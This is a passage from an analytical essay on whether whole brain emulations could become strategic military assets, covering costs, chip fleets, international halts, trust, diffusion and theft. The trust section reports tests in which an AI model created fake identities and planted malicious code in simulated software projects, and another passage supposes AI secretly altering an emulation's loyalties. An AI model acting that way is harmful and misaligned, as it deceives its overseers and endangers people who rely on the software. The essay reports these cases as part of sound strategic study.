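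Schons is more sceptical. He argues that the work has dozens of interdependent steps and that researchers learn much of the necessary skill through years of practice. Scientists might also discover that they need to label hundreds of different molecules in each neuron. Current methods show four to six per round of imaging, so imaging 200 would take at least 34 rounds.

If the LessWrong estimate is right, a state might develop its first emulation in little more than a year. But it would already have AI capable of running one of the most difficult scientific projects ever attempted. Such AI could probably also design weapons and break codes, so the state would have less need for an emulation.

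### What if countries agreed to stop developing AI?

An international halt could leave room for emulations if it came before AI could do everything they could. It would also have to last until someone had built one. If the chance that the agreement collapses is the same every month, the chance that it lasts for T years is

P(T) = e^(−T/L)

where L is its average lifetime in years. An agreement with an average lifetime of five years has an 82% chance of lasting one year, but less than a 2% chance of lasting twenty. For even odds of lasting twenty years, its average lifetime would have to be about 29 years. A short halt is therefore enough only if countries already have AI that can build emulations within a year or so and agree to use it for that purpose.

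Starting early would help little, according to the LessWrong analysis. It estimates that spending $100 million on emulation before advanced AI arrives would bring the first emulation forward by about 0.3 months and raise the chance of finishing before a halt collapsed by less than one percentage point. It puts the chance of a halt in a world where emulations would be useful at about 1%. The 0.3-month and 1% figures are guesses, but the first rests on the reasonable assumption that advanced AI would quickly redo most of the early work.

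The agreement would also have to allow emulations. Inspectors enforcing a halt would probably look for large clusters of chips, and an emulation needs one. They could ask the cluster's owners to use chips without the circuits that speed up AI calculations. An emulation can't use those circuits anyway, and a cluster of H100s would do AI arithmetic about 15 times more slowly without them. Even then, governments might ban the project because they worried it would discover learning rules that improved AI.

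If countries had stopped AI development in December 2026, armed forces could still have used already existing models that break into networks for $168. An emulation would have been useful mainly for work requiring judgement, which living people could do for $200 an hour.

### Would an emulated officer be easier to trust than an AI?

States have good reasons to distrust AI with sensitive work. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, describes tests in which an OpenAI model created fake identities and put malicious code into simulated open-source software projects. The attacks touched no real systems, but an armed force would dismiss an officer who behaved like this in more than a quarter of exercises.

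An emulated officer would have some advantages over an AI system. The original officer would have passed background checks and served for years, and colleagues could say how she behaved under pressure. The emulation's motives would also be more familiar than an AI's.

Those advantages apply fully only if the emulation is accurate. According to the LessWrong analysis, scanning someone might produce a person who is "effectively drunk or insane". Even an accurate emulation would live in circumstances that no background check was designed for, and might have strong reasons to resent its owners. Background checks also fail with ordinary people, such as Klaus Fuchs, who passed them before he gave the American bomb design to the Soviet Union.

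AI is also much cheaper to test. 300 runs of AISI's network test would cost about $50,000 at the median price, while 300 one-hour tests of an emulation would cost about $18 million in the base case. Researchers have studied the inner workings of AI models for years, and millions of people use them and report faults. The first emulation would have no such record. Schons began studying emulation partly because he hoped it could help give AI human values, but he has become less certain of this because AI is developing so fast.

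A state that distrusted AI might still have to rely on it to build the emulation. If AI had traced the neurons and written the update rules, it could have changed the emulation's loyalties in a way that no human inspector would find. The state could avoid this risk by using only people and simpler software, but would then have to wait decades.

Distrust of AI is mainly a reason to employ living people, who can use AI for limited tasks and check its work. Los Alamos already uses OpenAI's models for nuclear weapons research. An emulation would become attractive only if the state needed many copies of one trusted person, and at first it could afford very few.

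### When only one person will do

The remaining reason to use an emulation is that it might know something nobody else does. A state might want a dead weapons designer's experience, for example, but better AI would reduce the value of some of that knowledge. If the designer knew how to make a difficult material, AI might find another way by running experiments. But an emulation of a foreign president's adviser might remember what the president had said in private, which AI could not work out unless someone had left a record.

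Ten accepted hours of questioning would cost only $1.8 million in the base case, which a government might pay during a crisis. But scanning the adviser's brain would cost billions, and a generic emulation built from many people's brain data would not have the adviser's memories. The government would also need to have preserved the brain soon after the adviser's death, perhaps years before it knew what it wanted to ask.

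## When would emulations become a strategic asset?

An emulation that can do a job well enough to justify its price may still not shift the balance between states. For example, a government might think it worth $1.8 million to question an emulation of a dead adviser for ten hours, but its rivals would not have to change their plans because of it.

### Three thresholds

| | It can do a job | It is worth its price | A fleet shifts the balance |
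|---|---|---|---|
| Success criterion | 6a, for one job | 6a, for a job that nobody can do more cheaply | 6a, for work that rivals can't match or easily counter |
| Speed | Enough to meet the deadline | Enough to keep the hourly cost below the value of the work | About human speed, except for work with no deadline |
| Usable fraction | Above zero, if staff can recognise good work | Same condition as speed | High, with little checking by people |
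| Cost | Irrelevant | Below the value of the work | Low enough to run hundreds or thousands |
| Copying | Unnecessary | Unnecessary if one worker can repay the cost | Necessary, unless a single result is enough |

To do a job, an emulation has to finish acceptable work in time:

s × u ≥ hours of work / hours available

Suppose a codebreaking problem takes 500 hours of good work and the navy needs the answer within a year, which is 8,760 hours. Then the emulation's speed relative to a human (s) multiplied by the usable fraction of its time (u) must be at least 500/8,760, or 0.057. If a third of its time is usable, it must run at about a sixth of human speed or faster. A frozen emulation might still fail at that speed, because the problem takes weeks of learning.

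An emulation is worth running if

s × u > hourly rent / V

where V is the most the state should pay for an accepted hour, given its alternatives. The rent in the base case is $59,000 an hour. If V is $1 million, the emulation again needs to run at about a sixth of human speed. If a $200-an-hour specialist could do the same work, it would need to run at 885 times human speed on the same chips. Better AI would push V down further.

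A state deciding whether to develop an emulation has to count the development cost, which a state that already owns one can ignore. If that cost is $30 billion, as assumed earlier, V has to be about $1.2 million an hour to justify developing a single emulation that works for ten years.

Shifting the military balance would normally take many emulations, because armed forces and weapons programmes employ thousands of people. One emulation might be enough if it produced a result as important as Bill Tutte's work on the Lorenz cipher machine. Being able to copy the emulation would then matter much less, though an advantage gained from codebreaking might end as soon as the enemy changed its ciphers.

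Rivals may also react to a technology that doesn't work. Bostrom (2014) writes in *Superintelligence* that talks on deep cuts in nuclear arms stalled in the 1980s over the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan for a missile shield. The United States never completed the shield, but Soviet leaders had to plan for it. A rumour that a state had emulated its best strategists could have a similar effect for a while.

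The Indian think tank ORF (2026) warns that military emulations could speed up decisions and make it harder to tell who was responsible for them, and so raise the risk of escalation. Slow emulations would not speed up decisions, but they could still obscure responsibility, because a rival might not know whether an order came from an officer, an emulation or an altered copy.

### A fleet on a million chips

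At $2 per chip-hour, renting a million H100s would cost a state $17.5 billion a year. In the base case, that is enough chips to run 50 emulations, which together would produce 146,000 accepted hours a year, about as many as 73 full-time employees work.

The fleet would cost $17.5 billion a year, about an eighth of the more than $140 billion that the US Department of Defense spends annually on research, development and testing. The same money would employ almost 44,000 specialists at $200 an hour. Los Alamos alone has more than 10,000 staff. An extra 73 workers could make a difference in nuclear weapons design, where the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, but a rival would not notice them in most other fields.

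If the emulations became a hundred times more efficient, the same chips could run 5,000 of them, which would do the work of 7,300 employees. That is not far below the roughly 9,000 people who worked at Bletchley Park near the end of the war. An accepted hour would still cost $1,200, six times as much as a specialist's, so the state would need a reason to prefer emulations. It would also need 730 full-time checkers if each accepted hour took six minutes to check.

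Cheaper chips could eventually provide the hundredfold gain. Sandberg and Bostrom found that the memory a dollar could buy had been growing tenfold every 4.8 years, a rate that would yield a hundredfold gain in just under ten years. But the cost of renting chips rose in 2026, so a state could not count on that trend. Simplifying the model might achieve the same gain sooner.

If Sandberg and Bostrom's level 5 estimate is right, the million chips could run only one emulation, at 1/150 of human speed. It would produce about 19 accepted hours of work a year, each costing roughly $900 million.

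A large fleet of emulated physicists also could not do most of the work in a weapons programme, because it could not replace the construction workers and building operators. The Manhattan Project employed about 130,000 people at its peak, and according to Bostrom the vast majority were in these two groups.

### Which assumption matters most?

The table starts with the fleet of 50 and a budget of $17.5 billion a year, then changes one assumption at a time.

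| Change | Accepted hours a year | Compared with base case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 146,000 | 1 |
| Chips rent for $2.95 an hour | 99,000 | 0.68 |
| Each emulation needs 10,000 chips | 292,000 | 2 |
| Each neuron needs 500 compartments | 12,000 | 1/12 |
| The 2008 estimate for level 5 is right | 19 | 1/7,500 |
| Emulations run at five times human speed | 730,000 | 5 |
| They run at a tenth of human speed | 14,600 | 1/10 |
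| They run at 1/120 of human speed | 1,200 | 1/120 |
| All of their time is usable | 438,000 | 3 |
| Owners reject four-fifths of the work | 29,200 | 1/5 |
| Copying fails, and the state can afford one scan | 2,920 | 1/50 |

The level of detail an emulation needs affects output by far the most. Output is 15,000 times lower under the 2008 estimate than in the optimistic case of 10,000 chips. The required detail is also among the least certain assumptions. Zanichelli and colleagues describe it as a central, unresolved question. They say scientists poorly understand the importance of features such as specific proteins, glial cells (brain cells other than neurons) and gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells). They expect experiments on worms, fish and flies to show which of these a model can leave out.

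Copying matters more as emulations get cheaper, because a state that can't copy has only one worker, however many it could afford to run. Losing the ability to copy cuts output 50-fold for a state that could run 50 emulations and 5,000-fold for one that could run 5,000. Scanning 5,000 people separately at $30 billion each would cost $150 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year.

The usable fraction would matter more in practice than the table suggests. If people can't tell an emulation's good plans from its bad ones, they can't safely accept any of them, so the usable fraction for war planning is zero and running more copies wouldn't help.

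Several of these assumptions would also change together. A model that needs finer detail will run more slowly on the same chips, and its owners will have had less time to test it, so they may reject more of its work. The first emulations could therefore do worse than any single row suggests.

### Could early emulations give one state a decisive advantage?

Bostrom discusses decisive strategic advantage mainly in connection with machine superintelligence, which might come from AI or from improved emulations. He argues that a project is likely to gain such an advantage if it goes from human-level to vastly superhuman ability before its nearest rival can follow.

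In one of his examples, the whole process takes a year and the leading project is six months ahead. Progress is slow for nine months, until the system can drive most of its own improvement. It then reaches strong superintelligence in only three more months. The leader finishes three months before its rival reaches the point where progress speeds up, and could use that time to shut the rival down.

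Early emulations would not meet the main premise, because they would be at best about as able as the people they were copied from. Fifty emulated researchers running at human speed or slower would contribute very little to improving emulations compared with the thousands of people and AI systems already working on it. Many thousands of them might contribute much more.

Bostrom also looks at six Cold War technologies, in which the leader was between one month and five years ahead. If a rival improves at the same rate as the leader but starts L months later, and performance doubles every d months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 2^(L/d). The table shows this factor for emulations.

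| Lag | Technology with that lag | Lead if emulations improve twofold every two years | Lead if they improve twofold every six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | Human spaceflight | 1.03 times | 1.1 times |
| 4 months | Satellites | 1.1 times | 1.6 times |
| 49 months | Atomic bomb | 4.1 times | 287 times |
| 60 months | Missiles with several independently aimed warheads | 5.7 times | 1,024 times |

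Only improvements that the rival can't buy should count toward the leader's advantage. Cheaper chips help both sides unless one can stop the other from getting them. With slow improvement and a lag as long as the atomic bomb's, the leader might run 200 emulations to its rival's 50, which is far too few for domination. With fast improvement, it might run about 14,000 to the rival's 50. A lead that large could be a serious strategic advantage, but it would require eight doublings without the method leaking.

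An emulation project would be difficult to keep secret. Bostrom thinks that such projects would be easier to monitor than AI projects because they require a lot of equipment, and that steady advances would probably precede the breakthrough. Sandberg's later modelling suggests that a surprise is more likely if the last obstacle is neuroscience. Even then, a project that needed thousands of microscopes would be hard to hide while it was scanning a human brain.

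The fleet of 50 is far from world domination. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, the AI researcher Paul Christiano points out that a team with a billion dollars would still be smaller than the world's militaries if it became 1,000 times more productive. The fleet starts at about 1/600 of the productivity of ordinary specialists, and world military spending was about $2.7 trillion in 2024, or 155 times the fleet's budget. The fleet would therefore have to become roughly 90,000 times more productive to do as much work as that money could buy at specialist rates.

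Another member of the group, diegocaleiro, objects that a project doesn't have to outproduce everyone, because it could steal resources or concentrate on the small part of the economy that mattered most. Christiano replies that a rich project is more likely to have its own assets seized than to get away with large-scale theft. He thinks a decisive advantage would require a rapid change that surprised most of the world. A great power would already have an army, so it would need less than a 90,000-fold gain. But if it relied mostly on that army, the emulations would account for only a small part of its advantage.

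A state might also decline to use such a lead. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, and Bostrom thinks it may have been in a position to gain a decisive military advantage. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann were among those who supported threatening or launching a first strike. The government instead proposed international control of nuclear technology, but Stalin rejected the proposal. Members of the reading group disagreed about whether the monopoly was decisive, since the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory and industry to Germany. An advantage of 73 extra researchers is much smaller than a nuclear monopoly and clearly would not be decisive.

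### Would rivals copy the technology or work around it?

Rivals that could build emulations might choose not to. Political scientist Michael Horowitz's *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) explains how military innovations spread by how much money they require and how much an armed force must reorganise to use them. It describes aircraft carriers as demanding in both ways, since a navy needs the ships and has to learn a different way of fighting. Most countries therefore gave up competing, sided with the United States, or bought submarines and anti-ship missiles to threaten its carriers.

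Nuclear weapons cost a great deal but required less reorganisation. Even crude ones were enormously powerful, and they widened the gap between the major powers and everyone else. Many states that could have built them relied on an American alliance instead. As knowledge spread and the cost fell, more states became able to build them.

Early emulations would be expensive, like nuclear weapons, but less powerful. How much reorganisation they required would depend on the job. A weapons laboratory could send written questions to an emulated designer and review the answers as usual. An army that wanted emulated commanders would have to change its chain of command, train officers to obey software, and decide who was responsible for the software's mistakes. Horowitz's theory therefore suggests that laboratories would adopt emulations long before headquarters did. Defects in the emulations would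 also do less harm in laboratories.

The theory also suggests that many rivals would look for a cheaper response. They could change their ciphers more often, threaten the data centre, or buy more AI. If spending a few hundred million dollars on such measures cancelled most of the benefit of a $17.5 billion fleet, the fleet would be a poor strategic asset even if every emulation worked well.

Being first could even become a disadvantage. When Britain introduced the dreadnought, a new kind of battleship, it made older battleships obsolete, including its own. Horowitz argues that this helped Germany catch up, because Germany had fewer old ships to replace. The first state to emulate a brain might similarly spend tens of billions of dollars on scanners and hardware designed for an unnecessarily detailed model, while a latecomer could start with a simpler one.

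Horowitz's cases are all innovations that people used in war or to deter it, and several involved weapons whose effects everyone could see. Emulations would mostly do thinking, so rivals might find it much harder to judge what a fleet of emulations could do. They might ignore a real threat or spend heavily to match one that doesn't exist.

### A head start or a warning?

The best argument for building a weak first emulation is that it could lead to better ones. Its owners could use it to find out which details an emulation doesn't need, and their staff would learn to prepare tissue, correct errors and keep a simulated mind stable. Much of this knowledge would be tacit, so rivals could not get it from published papers. Bostrom adds that a follower can fall so far behind that it can no longer use the leader's discoveries.

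According to *Superintelligence 27*, from the same reading group, Bostrom suggests that the leader in emulation might also be able to develop AI with little disturbance from others. This would require emulations to arrive while important AI remains to be developed, which now looks unlikely.

However, a working emulation would settle the biggest uncertainty for everyone, including rivals, by showing that brains can be emulated and at roughly what cost. Bostrom notes that demonstrating an invention can encourage others to develop it independently, and that fear of falling behind can make them work harder. In many of his Cold War cases, the follower also benefited from spying and public information.

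Rivals would probably have warning even before the first human emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated that if computing power is the limiting factor, a project could afford to emulate a macaque monkey about three to five years before a human, and a mouse 11 to 19 years before. The essay *a case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a team must produce partial emulations before a whole one, and that these would give AI researchers useful capabilities. If so, some of the most valuable results might leak before a whole emulation existed.

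Secrecy can still preserve a lead for a while. In the early 1970s, British government cryptographers knew of two ideas that are central to modern encryption, which academics discovered independently in 1976 and 1978. A lead of a few years could be very useful in cryptography, because an idea takes almost no time or money to apply. It would be less useful to the owners of a slow emulation, who might spend all of it waiting for test results.

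A weak emulation is more valuable as a step toward better ones if its owners can improve it quickly, while slow improvement makes it more valuable to rivals. A state that expected to take ten years to get from one poor emulation to a useful fleet would have good reason to keep working on animals, where each success would cost less and attract less attention. It would gain less experience with human minds, but would avoid creating a person who might suffer for little benefit.

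### Theft, openness and war

Someone who stole a snapshot would get the benefit of the scan without paying for it. Sending 3 petabytes over a one-gigabit connection would take about nine months, so guards might notice. But a few dozen large solid-state drives could hold the same data, and an insider could carry them out in a suitcase. The update rules and simulation software would take up far less space and might be more useful to a rival that wanted to emulate its own experts.

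Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, conclude that much of the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Emulation seems comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their computing power, but it is more likely to destabilise relations between states if that power is easy to steal.

An early emulation would be hard to run on stolen computing power. For it to run at human speed, its 20,000 chips would have to exchange signals about every tenth of a millisecond, and messages between computers in different cities take many times longer. A thief would therefore need to take over most of a large data centre and keep it running unnoticed. But after a hundredfold gain in efficiency, an emulation would need only 200 chips. Many companies have that many in one place, so theft would become a much greater danger at the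 same time as emulations became worth stealing.

Eckersley and Sandberg think it is probably safer for emulation to arrive sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start. Their case for an early arrival is weaker now than in 2014. If an emulation needs only 20,000 chips, the world already has enough chips for about 2,000 emulations, and each year of delay adds capacity for more. But if the 2008 estimate for level 5 is right, computers are still slow enough for the argument to apply.

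Their advice on openness also depends on security. Publishing the research should make the technology safer if developers can secure the computers that run emulations, but may make it more dangerous if insecurity is deep and unavoidable. They tentatively favour open research and open-source software because they see some reason to expect that security is achievable. Recent tests in which AI models broke into a well-defended network make achievable security harder to assume, although defenders can use the same models to find and repair weaknesses.

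Open research would lose the leading state most of its head start. It would also let rivals see how weak the first emulations were, which could stop them from preparing for a fleet of emulations that didn't exist. If the state kept its work secret to preserve a small lead, its rivals might imagine that the lead was much larger and start racing to catch up.
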